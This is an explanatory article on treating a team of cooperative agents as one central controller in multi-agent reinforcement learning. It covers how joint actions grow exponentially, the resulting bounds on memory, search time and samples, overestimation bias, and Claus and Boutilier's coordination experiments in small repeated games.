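# Controlling Many Agents as One: Joint Actions, Their Exponential Growth, and Where Central Control Stops

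## Treating many agents as one decision-maker

A multi-agent system consists of an environment and several agents, each of which observes something of the environment and acts in it. Examples include warehouse robots, drones monitoring a power plant, and teams of programs built on language models. When the agents share a goal, one simple way to control them is to treat them as a single agent. At every time step, one decision-maker, the central controller, chooses a joint action, which is a list containing one action for each agent. This removes the problem of coordinating separate decision-makers, but the controller must choose among a great many joint actions, and the approach requires conditions that real teams often fail to meet.

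The idea is most exact in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a toy problem in which three robots move about a grid and collect apples. Every robot and every apple has a fixed skill level, and a group of robots can collect an apple if they stand next to it and their levels add up to at least the apple's. At each time step, each robot takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, try to collect, or do nothing. In the cooperative version, every robot receives a reward of 1 whenever any of them collects an apple.

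### The problem for a single robot

With only one robot, the standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a distribution over starting states. In the apple problem, a state lists the robot's position and which apples remain. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it reached its current state.

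A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return, the average of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an apple collected three steps from now counts for $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, as much as one collected now, so the best policy collects apples sooner when it can.

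The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

A robot that has the Q-values has solved its problem, since it need only take the action with the highest one. The trouble is that it usually starts out without $T$ and $R$. Q-learning gets round this by keeping a table of estimates and correcting one entry after each step:

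$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y.$$

The number $y$ is a new estimate, made from the reward just received and the best estimate for the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a table of zeros, when the robot collects an apple, the entry for "collect" in that state rises to 0.1. Later, the robot steps into that state from the neighbouring square. It gets no reward for the step, but the entry for the step rises to $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.009$. Over many episodes, the entries also rise for steps further back along the paths that lead to the apple.

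Q-learning provably converges to the optimal policy if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate (its values must sum to infinity and their squares to a finite number). Albrecht and colleagues note that people often hold $\alpha$ constant in practice, because learning can be slow under schedules that meet these conditions.

### From three robots to one chooser

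The model for a cooperating team, the multiagent Markov decision process (MMDP), comes from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. He used it in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) to study how far single-agent methods carry over to several agents. An MMDP has a set of $n$ agents, a set of states that all of them can see, and a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ and the reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ both take the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ as input, and all agents share the same reward. *ACPO* (2026), which presents a new training method for cooperative teams, still sets up its problem as Boutilier's MMDP.

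Turning an MMDP into an ordinary MDP takes almost no work. Form the set of all joint actions, $\mathbf{A} = A_1 \times A_2 \times A_3$. One member is (left, collect, do nothing), and for the three robots there are $6^3 = 216$ members. Now give each member a single label, say a number from 1 to 216. The functions $T$ and $R$ already took whole joint actions as their input, so they need no change, and $S$, $\mathbf{A}$, $T$ and $R$ together meet the definition of an MDP exactly. Its one agent has 216 actions that happen to have some internal structure. Q-learning then runs as before:

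$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s',\mathbf{a}'), \qquad Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\,y.$$

The result is a policy $\pi(s) = (a_1, a_2, a_3)$, and the last step is to give each robot its own part, $\pi_i(s) = a_i$. The method is exact. Every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so the controller never has to make a random choice whose result the robots would need to share.

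If every robot sees the full state, the controller need not be a separate machine. Each robot can carry a copy of $\pi$, work out the whole joint action and perform its own share without exchanging messages. Amato (2024) therefore warns in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the MMDP leaves open whether control is central or decentralised. But if each robot sees only its own corner of the grid, the copies no longer work from the same $s$, and the hand-out step fails. It works again if the robots pool their observations at every step. The history of their joint observations and actions then replaces the state, and the team faces a partially observable single-agent problem (a POMDP).

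### What the reduction buys

The most obvious gain is that the single-agent theorems still apply. The convergence proof for Q-learning does not depend on an action's internal structure, so Q-learning over joint actions converges to the best joint policy under the same two conditions as before. Albrecht and colleagues add that with a common reward the result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy gives any agent a higher return without lowering another's. Because the agents here all receive the same reward, no other policy gives any agent a higher return at all. However, convergence is guaranteed only in the limit of endless experience, and the learner must now keep trying all 216 joint actions in every state. The guarantee therefore gives little indication of what a controller will have learned when its training budget runs out.

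The second gain concerns the other agents. Suppose robot 1 learns alone and treats its teammates as part of the scenery. The transition function that it faces is then

$$T_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2, a_3} T(s' \mid s, (a_1,a_2,a_3))\, \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, \pi_3(a_3 \mid s),$$

which contains the policies of robots 2 and 3. Those policies change as the robots learn, and so the world that robot 1 is trying to learn about changes too. Say that robots 1 and 2, both of level 1, stand beside an apple of level 2, with robot 3 far away. Early in training robot 2 acts at random, and robot 1's attempts to collect succeed about one time in six. Once robot 2 has learned to collect, the same attempt in the same state succeeds almost every time. A central learner sees no such drift, because (collect, collect, do nothing) works in that state on the first day and on the last. The transition function over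 joint actions is fixed, as the convergence theorem requires. Some movement does remain, since any Q-learner corrects its estimates towards other estimates that are themselves still changing, but a single robot on its own has that problem as well.

Third, the central solution gives a ceiling. A controller that has everyone's information can always imitate a team of separate deciders, by computing what each of them would have done, so the best central policy is at least as good as the best decentralised one. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, proved this at the level of Q-values, for teams whose members each act on partial observations of their own:

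$$Q^* \le Q_{\text{POMDP}} \le Q_{\text{MDP}}.$$

Here $Q^*$ is the value function of the best decentralised team, $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ that of a controller that pools the team's observations, and $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ that of a controller that sees the true state. The bound is useful even if no one plans to build a central controller. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) proposes adding it as a constraint to narrow the search for a good decentralised policy.

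A central policy also serves as a benchmark for decentralised ones. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) studied the inspection and repair of a system with four components. They kept the system small so that they could compute a near-optimal central policy and compare decentralised learners with it. On average, the learners fell short of the central policy by 0.3% when the system needed all four components to work, and by 10.3% when it needed only one.

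The theorem compares the best central policy with the best decentralised one, whereas an experiment compares the policies that learning algorithms happened to find. In the harder system, the best of the decentralised algorithms came within 6.3% of the central policy. Acting separately therefore accounts for a loss of at most 6.3% there, and the rest of the average loss comes from the algorithms. For the same reason, a half-trained central controller can easily do worse than a well-trained team.

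### When the agents are not of one mind

The single-agent view assumes that the whole team settles on the same joint action, but a common reward does not ensure this. If robots 1 and 2, again of level 1, stand midway between two apples of level 2, going left together and going right together are both optimal, while splitting up earns nothing. Each robot can solve the MMDP perfectly, find both optimal joint actions, and still follow a different one from its partner. If each chooses by tossing its own coin, they split up half the time. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) reduces this problem to a game with two players and two actions each, in which matching choices pay 10 and anything else pays 0. A central controller avoids the problem by picking one of the two optimal joint actions for both robots.

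Claus and Boutilier name three remedies for agents without a controller. One is communication, as when robot 1 announces "left" and robot 2 follows. If sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, communication lets the agents do as well as they would under central control. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that in this case a team loses nothing when its members tell each other everything, and that its problem then reduces to a single-agent POMDP.

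The agents can instead follow a convention, which Boutilier also calls a social law, such as "when two apples are equally good, take the one further left". The robots then don't need to exchange messages while they work, but somebody has to set the convention beforehand, and the robots must agree on when there is a tie.

The remaining remedy is to learn to coordinate through repeated play. In the simplest scheme, fictitious play, each agent counts how often every other agent has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as that agent's strategy, and picks its best reply. Once the robots have gone left together a few times, the counts favour left, and each further trip left strengthens that preference. Claus and Boutilier's experiments later showed that agents can settle on a joint action that is not the best available. Boutilier emphasised coordinating locally, one state at a time. The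 robots in the example need a rule for the squares between the two apples, but not for states with only one best joint action.

### Central, joint-action and independent learning

Learning values for joint actions is not the same thing as choosing joint actions, and the vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. In central learning a single learner holds the values $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ and commands every agent. Claus and Boutilier defined two other kinds of learner, both of which choose only for themselves. An independent learner keeps values for its own actions and updates them without regard to what anybody else did. A joint-action learner keeps values for joint actions, just as a central learner does, but it controls only its own part and has to guess the rest. It therefore holds beliefs about the others, in the form of observed frequencies, and scores each of its own actions by the average

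$$\text{EV}(a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} Q(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \Pr{}_{i}(a_j),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $\Pr_i(a_j)$ is agent $i$'s estimate of how likely agent $j$ is to choose $a_j$.

Suppose robots 1 and 2 stand beside the level-2 apple again. If both collect, the return is 1; if robot 1 tries alone, it is 0. Robot 1 could also walk off to a small apple that it can collect alone, which is worth 0.5 after discounting, whatever robot 2 does. A central controller with a table of these returns orders both robots to collect. Now let robot 1 be a joint-action learner with the same table, and suppose that robot 2 has so far collected only 30% of the time. Robot 1 values "collect" at 0.3 and walks off, although its table lists the better joint action. An independent learner has only one value for "collect", averaged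 over whatever robot 2 was doing, and that value also drifts towards 0.3. The joint-action learner has more information than the independent learner but makes the same choice here, because it cannot make robot 2 collect.

| | Learns values for | Chooses | Needs to know, besides the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central learning | joint actions | the whole joint action | the common reward |
| Joint-action learner | joint actions | its own action | the reward and what the others did |
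| Independent learner | its own actions | its own action | the reward |

Usage varies somewhat. Albrecht and colleagues, for instance, also count as joint-action learning several algorithms for agents whose rewards differ.

### What central control assumes

Central control rests on four assumptions. First, the agents have one objective, so a joint action can have a single score. Second, they pool their information, so the controller has whatever any of them observes. Third, reports reach the controller and commands reach the agents in time to act; Amato gives "fast, free, and perfect communication" as the typical case. Fourth, there is enough computation and data to find a good joint action among all the possible ones. The apple problem satisfies the first three by construction, since its robots share a reward, see the whole grid and run in one computer program. Whether it satisfies the fourth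 depends on the number of robots.

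## How the number of joint actions grows and what it costs

The three robots have 216 joint actions because any of robot 1's six actions can go with any of robot 2's, and each of those 36 pairs with any of robot 3's. The same argument works for any team, so the number of joint actions, $M$, is the product of the agents' action counts:

$$M = |\mathbf{A}| = |A_1| \times |A_2| \times \dots \times |A_n|.$$

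If each of $n$ agents has $k$ actions, the number of joint actions is $k^n$, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Albrecht and colleagues point out that with five robots instead of three, the count is 7,776. Ten agents with only five actions each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions. Even adding a lamp that the controller can only switch on or off doubles the total.

The number of states often grows too, because each new robot adds a position. In the 11-by-11 grid with two apples that Albrecht and colleagues use in one of their tests, a robot can stand on any of 121 squares and each apple is either there or gone, so $n$ robots have up to $121^n \times 2^2$ states (slightly fewer if robots cannot share a square). One more robot multiplies the states by 121 and the joint actions by 6, so it multiplies the pairs of states and joint actions by 726. A robot that learns alone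 but sees the whole grid also faces the growth in states, but the factor of 6 arises because a central controller chooses for every robot.

### Memory

A central Q-learner with a table needs one entry for each pair of a state and a joint action, or $|S| \times M$ entries. At four bytes per entry, the apple problem on this grid needs the following:

| Robots | Joint actions | States (at most) | Table entries | Memory |
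|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 484 | 2,904 | 12 kilobytes |
| 2 | 36 | 58,564 | 2.1 million | 8.4 megabytes |
| 3 | 216 | 7.1 million | 1.5 billion | 6.1 gigabytes |
| 4 | 1,296 | 857 million | 1.1 trillion | 4.4 terabytes |
| 5 | 7,776 | 104 billion | 807 trillion | 3.2 petabytes |

A laptop can hold the table for three robots, while the one for five would fill a good part of a data centre.

Replacing the table with a neural network removes the need for a row for each state, because the network can take a description of the state as its input. It does not automatically remove the need for a separate value for each joint action, because the usual network for Q-learning has one output per action. If the last hidden layer has 128 units, each output needs 128 weights and a bias. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, so the final layer alone needs $129 \times 9{,}765{,}625$,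 or about 1.26 billion, parameters.

The designer can instead feed the joint action into the network along with the state and have it output a single number. Ten agents then need only 50 extra inputs, one for each action of each agent. But a network of modest size cannot represent every possible assignment of values to 9,765,625 joint actions. If the values can be anything, the number of parameters needed to specify the Q-values, or a model of the environment, grows at least exponentially with the number of agents, according to *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023). Using a small network therefore assumes that the values follow some pattern, which is often a reasonable assumption.

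### Time to find the best joint action

The controller also has to find the largest of the $M$ values, both to act greedily and to compute the target $y$ in the Q-learning update. If the values follow no known pattern, it must check all of them to be sure of finding the largest. At one microsecond per value, this takes 0.2 milliseconds for three robots with six actions and about 10 seconds for ten agents with five. For twenty agents with five actions, one scan takes three years.

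A learner that stores its values in a table can avoid most of this work. Each update changes only one entry, so the learner can keep the entries for each state in a priority queue, with the largest on top, and move only the changed entry. For 9,765,625 entries, that takes about 23 steps, but the table is far too big to store. A neural network that takes the joint action as input is easy to store, but each update to its weights shifts the values of all joint actions at once, so the priority queue doesn't help and the search remains slow. Methods that avoid the full scan rely on some structure in the values, such as a sum of terms that each involve only a few agents.

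### Samples

Memory and computing time can be bought, but experience is often harder to get, especially with real robots. How much experience a learner needs depends on how much it can infer about other joint actions from trying one, which in the worst case is almost nothing.

Imagine a problem with a single state, in which one joint action pays 1 and all others pay 0. The learner knows this and lacks only the identity of the paying one, which somebody has picked at random. Suppose that it has tried $m$ different joint actions and earned nothing. It now knows that the paying one is among the remaining $M - m$, each of which is equally likely, so it makes no difference which one it tries next. Whatever order the learner follows, the paying joint action is equally likely to come at any place in that order, and the average number of tries is

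$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + M}{M} = \frac{M+1}{2}.$$

This is 108.5 tries for three robots with six actions each and 4,882,813 for ten agents with five each. In the worst case, the learner tries the rewarded joint action last and needs all $M$ tries.

The argument does not depend on the learner's internal design, so a better algorithm or a larger network would not help. Splitting the controller into separate learners would not help either. Ten independent learners have only five actions each to explore, but none of them receives a reward until all ten choose correctly at the same time. If they choose at random, they need $M$ tries on average, about twice as many as a controller that never repeats a joint action.

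The apple problem contains a small example of this, in which four robots of level 1 stand around an apple of level 4. Only one of their 1,296 joint actions, the one in which all four collect, earns a reward at that step. Adding six more robots far from any apple raises the number of joint actions to 60,466,176, but the new robots' actions don't affect the reward, so $6^6 = 46{,}656$ of these joint actions collect the apple. The share is still one in 1,296, and a random search takes no longer than before. The product of the action counts is thus what a learner needs in the worst case, and many real problems are much easier. A learner with a plain table gains little from this, however, because it holds a separate entry for each of the 46,656 successful joint actions and cannot detect that they differ only in ways that don't affect the reward.

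Random rewards raise the cost further, since one try no longer settles what a joint action is worth. Statisticians study this as the problem of finding the best arm of a slot machine with $K$ arms. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the standard result: to find an arm within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability $1-\delta$, a learner needs a number of tries of at least the order of

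$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2} \log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Each joint action is one arm, so $K = M$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 300 tries per joint action, up to a constant factor.

### The bound for Markov decision processes

With many states, the learner must also find out where each joint action leads. The cleanest results assume a simulator that the learner can set to any state and any joint action, as often as it likes. The simplest method, which researchers call the plug-in approach, is to draw the same number of next states for every pair, estimate the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and solve the estimated MDP as if it were the true one. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved that the plug-in approach finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from a number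 of samples of the order of

$$\frac{|S|\,M}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2} \log\frac{|S|\,M}{\delta},$$

where $M$ takes the place of the single agent's number of actions. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1.

With 100 states, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the largest possible return is 10, so the error can be at most a tenth of the range. Leaving out the constant factor, three robots with six actions each need about 280 million samples, five robots about 13 billion, and ten agents with five actions each about 23 trillion. Almost all of the increase comes from the number of pairs. The number of samples per pair depends on $M$ only through the logarithm, so it rises from about 13,000 for the three robots to about 24,000 for the ten agents.

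No method of this kind can do much better. Zurek and Chen also proved a lower bound of the same form for learners that decide in advance how many samples to take of each pair. An older bound, which also covers learners that adapt as they go, has $\log(1/\delta)$ in place of the longer logarithm but still grows in proportion to $|S|\,M$. Azar and Munos (2012) had already given this formula in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* as both an upper and a lower bound for estimating the Q-values, but Zurek and Chen found gaps in the proof of the lower bound that Azar and colleagues published in 2013. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that researchers settled the limits for several of the main tabular models only very recently.

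These figures are optimistic for a real team. Without a simulator, the robots have to reach a state before they can try actions there. Also, the bound is for a method that builds a model of the environment, and according to Chen and colleagues, standard versions of Q-learning need more than the optimal number of samples in some regimes.

### A way to need far fewer samples, and what it gives up

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, call the dependence on the product of the agents' action counts the "curse of multiagents". They describe it as prohibitive in practice for as few as ten agents with ten actions each, which have ten billion joint actions. Function approximation, which replaces tables with networks or simpler formulas, doesn't remove this dependence by itself. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) points to algorithms that can handle very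 large state spaces but still need a number of samples that depends on the product.

In Jin and colleagues' own algorithm, V-learning, each agent stores values for states but not for joint actions. It chooses among its own actions with a rule designed to do well even if an opponent sets the rewards. For teams of any size, the number of episodes needed grows with the largest single action count, or its square, depending on the type of solution sought, rather than with the product of all the action counts. With ten agents and five actions each, that factor is 5 or 25 instead of 9,765,625.

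This result is consistent with the argument about the single rewarded joint action because the two concern different goals. V-learning finds an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose that the four robots around the level-4 apple all do nothing. If one of them starts to collect, the apple stays where it is, so no robot gains by changing alone, and doing nothing is an equilibrium of that one-step choice. Such a joint action is an agent-by-agent optimum, which no single agent can improve, although a better joint action may exist. V-learning may stop at such a point. A team that wants a guarantee of the best joint action still needs a number of trials that grows with the product of the agents' action counts.

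### Overestimated values

Having many joint actions also makes a Q-learner overestimate values. The target $y$ contains the largest estimate for the next state, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. If 216 joint actions all have a true value of 0 and the errors average 0, the largest estimate will still be well above 0.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, bound this effect for errors that are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected overestimate of the maximum is at most

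$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln M} = \sigma\sqrt{2 n \ln k}$$

for $n$ agents with $k$ actions each. A short derivation starts from the fact that the overestimate is at most $E$, the expected value of the largest error. For any $t > 0$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$e^{tE} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t \max_{\mathbf{a}} \epsilon_{\mathbf{a}}}\right] \le \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\epsilon_{\mathbf{a}}}\right] = M e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

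Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $E \le \ln M / t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln M}/\sigma$, which gives the bound $E \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$.

The overestimate grows slowly compared with the other problems. Its bound is $3.3\sigma$ for three robots with six actions each and $5.7\sigma$ for ten agents with five each, so multiplying the number of joint actions by 45,000 raises the bound by less than three quarters. The actual overestimate can be much smaller. If one joint action is far better than the others, its estimate will nearly always be the largest, and there is hardly any overestimate.

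The overestimate also depends on how the errors are distributed. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) gives the classic bound for errors spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, which is $\gamma\epsilon(M-1)/(M+1)$, where $M$ is the number of joint actions. One robot with six actions can have an overestimate of $0.71\gamma\epsilon$, and three such robots can have one of $0.99\gamma\epsilon$. Adding more robots can barely raise it further, because no error can exceed $\epsilon$.

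The bias is harmful because Q-learning feeds it back into later updates. An inflated target raises the estimate for the current state, which then enters the target for the state before it. If the maximum is too high by $b$ in every state, the errors add up to $\gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \gamma b/(1-\gamma)$, or $9b$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. A uniform error would not change which joint action looks best, but in practice the errors differ between states and can lead the controller to choose the wrong joint action.

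The standard remedy for overestimation with a single agent is Double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it. In a one-state example, *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) finds that Double Q-learning underestimates the best value, and that this error also grows with the number of actions. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2021) reports that in experiments with QMIX, which builds the joint value out of one value per agent, overestimation made learning diverge in some cases, and double estimators did not fix it.

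Averaging over joint actions instead of taking the maximum would dampen the lucky errors, but a full average has to cover exponentially many joint actions. Li and colleagues therefore average only over joint actions in which at most one agent departs from the greedy choice, and they give more weight to departures whose effects resemble those of the greedy action. For ten agents with five actions each, the average covers at most 50 joint actions.

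### Gradients that are almost always zero

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without taking a maximum over joint actions, so they avoid both the scan and the bias that comes with it. In the simplest version, the agents play once, observe the reward, and shift their probabilities towards the actions they just took, in proportion to the reward. On average, these shifts are in the direction that increases the expected reward fastest.

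In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) calculated how often a gradient estimated from a single joint action points the right way. In their example, each of $n$ agents chooses 0 or 1, at first with equal probability, and the team earns 1 if all of them choose 1. Otherwise the team earns nothing and the estimated gradient is zero. The estimate therefore points the right way with probability $0.5^n$, which is one in 1,024 for ten agents and about one in a million for twenty.

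Lowe and colleagues state the result for a slightly different reward, which is given whenever all the actions match, but their proof uses the version above. The difference matters because if all-0 is rewarded as much as all-1, the pulls towards 0 and 1 cancel at the starting point. The true gradient is then zero, so there is no right direction to find.

Here again, only one of the $M = 2^n$ joint actions brings a reward, and a central controller that starts out choosing evenly among them has the same one chance in 1,024 of picking it. Lowe and colleagues call the example "somewhat artificial" and connect the difficulty with sparse rewards. The difficulty depends heavily on the reward. Suppose instead that an odd number of agents receive a reward equal to the fraction of them that choose 1, and that we subtract the average reward of one half before each shift. When most agents choose 1, the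 reward is above average and the shift favours the actions just taken, which were mostly 1. When most choose 0, the reward is below average and the shift goes against those actions, which again favours 1. Every sample now shifts the controller toward choosing 1, although the number of joint actions is the same.

### Many decisions at once

The exponential growth in the robot example comes from the fact that each new robot brings its own action to choose. Albrecht and colleagues contrast this with a power plant that has 1,000 control variables, each with $k$ possible values. The plant has $k^{1000}$ possible settings. If $n$ agents divide the variables equally among themselves, each agent has $k^{1000/n}$ actions, and the number of joint actions is

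$$\left(k^{1000/n}\right)^n = k^{1000},$$

however many agents there are. The count depends on how many decisions somebody has to take at once, and a single agent in charge of the whole plant faces it in full.

Dividing the plant's 1,000 variables among 100 agents gives each agent fewer actions to choose from. With two values per variable, a single agent has $2^{1000}$ actions, or about $10^{301}$, whereas each of the 100 agents has 1,024. Whether this makes the search easier for the team depends on how the variables interact. If each group of ten affects only its own part of the plant, the agents can solve 100 small problems separately. But if only one setting of the whole plant works, the 100 agents have the same $2^{1000}$ settings to search as the single agent.

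## Learning the value of joint actions: algorithms and experiments

The bounds on samples apply to the hardest problems a learner could face, so they don't settle whether values for joint actions are worth learning on an ordinary problem. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s, mostly with two or three agents.

### Central Q-learning in full

Central Q-learning starts from a table in which every entry $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ is 0. At each time step, the controller does the following:

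1. It observes the state $s$.
2. With probability $\varepsilon$, it picks a joint action $\mathbf{a}$ at random. Otherwise it picks the one with the highest value in the table.
3. It sends each agent its part of $\mathbf{a}$ and observes the rewards and the next state $s'$.
4. It turns the agents' rewards into one number $r$. With a common reward, any agent's reward will do. Otherwise the designer needs a rule, such as adding them up.
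5. It corrects the entry $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ by the usual Q-learning update, using $r$ and the largest value in the table for $s'$.

Albrecht and colleagues compared this algorithm with independent Q-learning on an apple problem with two robots. Both robots have level 1 and start in the top corners of an 11-by-11 grid, with a small apple of level 1 and a large apple of level 2 near the middle. A robot earns 1/3 for collecting the small apple, and each robot earns 1/3 when they collect the large one together. Over 50 training runs, both methods learned the best joint policy, which takes 13 steps. One robot goes straight to the large apple and waits, while the other picks up the small apple on its way there.

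The independent learners reached the best joint policy sooner than the central learner did. Albrecht and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since an independent learner has six actions to try in each state and the central learner has 36. In general, independent learners are not guaranteed to reach the best joint policy.

### Learning joint values but choosing alone

Claus and Boutilier studied the joint-action learner in a simpler setting, a repeated game. Two agents choose their actions at the same time, receive a common reward, and face the same choice again. There are no states, so only what the agents have learned carries over from one round to the next.

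Suppose agent 1 has just played $a$, agent 2 has played $b$, and both have received $r$. With no next state to consider, agent 1 moves its value $Q(a,b)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $r$. It also adds one to its count of how often agent 2 has played $b$. Before the next round, it updates its beliefs from the counts and computes the expected value $\text{EV}(a)$ of each of its actions. It then plays $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\text{EV}(a)/T}$, which is called Boltzmann exploration. The temperature $T$ starts high and falls over time. If two actions have expected values of 5 and 4, the agent picks the better one 52% of the time at $T=10$ and almost always at $T=0.1$. The independent learners used the same exploration rule.

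### Three small games

The first test was the game in which matching choices give a reward of 10 and all others give 0. If both agents explored uniformly forever, an independent learner would value each of its actions at 5 and have no reason to prefer either. Boltzmann exploration prevents this because an agent plays an action more often when it happens to look better, which makes the matching action better for its partner. In 100 trials, the independent learners coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two matching pairs about half the time. The joint-action learners were slightly ahead after the same number of rounds.

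The penalty game adds a way to lose. Each cell of the table gives the common reward, and $k$ is zero or negative:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| Agent 1: B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

With $k=-100$ and a partner who still plays at random, A and C each give an average reward of $(10+0-100)/3=-30$, while B gives 2/3. Both agents therefore drift towards B, where neither gains by switching alone. This agent-by-agent optimum gives a reward of 2, although 10 was available. Against a random partner, A and C look better than B only if $k$ is above $-8$. Claus and Boutilier varied $k$ between $-100$ and 0 and found that larger penalties made joint-action learners less likely to reach a reward of 10. Independent learners showed the same general pattern.

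The climbing game has a single best cell, so the agents do not even have to choose between two equally good pairs:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best pair of actions is (A, A), but if one agent plays A while the other plays B, they lose 30. Against a random partner, actions A, B and C are worth −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 to agent 1, and −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 to agent 2. Both therefore begin with C and earn 5. While agent 1 keeps playing C, agent 2 discovers that B yields 6. Agent 1 then finds that its best response to B is also B, which yields 7. Neither agent can now gain by switching alone, since that yields at most 6. The learners in Claus and Boutilier's experiment followed this sequence and stayed at (B, B).

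Claus and Boutilier give conditions under which both kinds of learner almost surely end at an equilibrium. The learning rate must shrink as in ordinary Q-learning, the agents must keep trying all their actions with some randomness, and the share of exploratory choices must fall towards zero. The equilibrium need not be the best one, since both (A, A) and (B, B) satisfy the theorem.

### Why the joint table made so little difference

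A joint-action learner in the climbing game learns that (A, A) gives a reward of 11. If the rewards are fixed, nine tries are enough to fill in its nine-entry table. But like the robot that walked away from the level-2 apple, it chooses actions by their average reward, weighted by its beliefs about what the other agent will do, and never uses the 11 by itself. An independent learner arrives at nearly the same averages without a joint table. Claus and Boutilier attribute the joint-action learner's small advantage mainly to larger gaps between its averages, which make Boltzmann exploration favour the better action slightly more.

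Beliefs also change slowly. Suppose that the agents have played (B, B) 100 times, that agent 1 always takes the action with the highest score, and that agent 2 now switches to A permanently to get agent 1 to follow. Agent 1 will play A only once it believes that agent 2 plays A with probability above 36/47, or about 77%. It first plays B for four more rounds, and the team loses 30 points in each. It then plays C, which yields 0 against A, for 324 rounds until its belief passes the threshold. By then the team is 2,416 points behind where it would have been at (B, B), and at a gain of 4 per round it needs another 604 rounds to catch up.

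If agent 1 based its beliefs on only the last ten rounds, it would join in after eight rounds, and the team would recover its losses in 22 more. Claus and Boutilier mention that such limited histories worked well in their first trials, but they report no figures.

Their other remedy changed how the agents explore. Let $\text{MaxQ}(a)$ be the largest entry in row $a$, which is the payoff of $a$ when the partner makes the best possible reply. An agent that uses MaxQ in place of EV is optimistic about its partner. In the climbing game this would lead both agents to A. It fails in the penalty game because A and C both have a MaxQ of 10. The agents choose between them independently, and with $k=-10$ they average 0, which is worse than the safe payoff of 2.

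Claus and Boutilier therefore tried two compromises. One multiplies MaxQ by the agent's estimate of how likely the partner is to make the matching choice. The other averages MaxQ and EV. With $k=-10$, both led to a reward of 10 every time, and the second lost less reward during learning. The experiments were preliminary, but they show that the joint table already held the information the agents needed. Ordinary joint-action learners failed because of how they used the table to choose actions.

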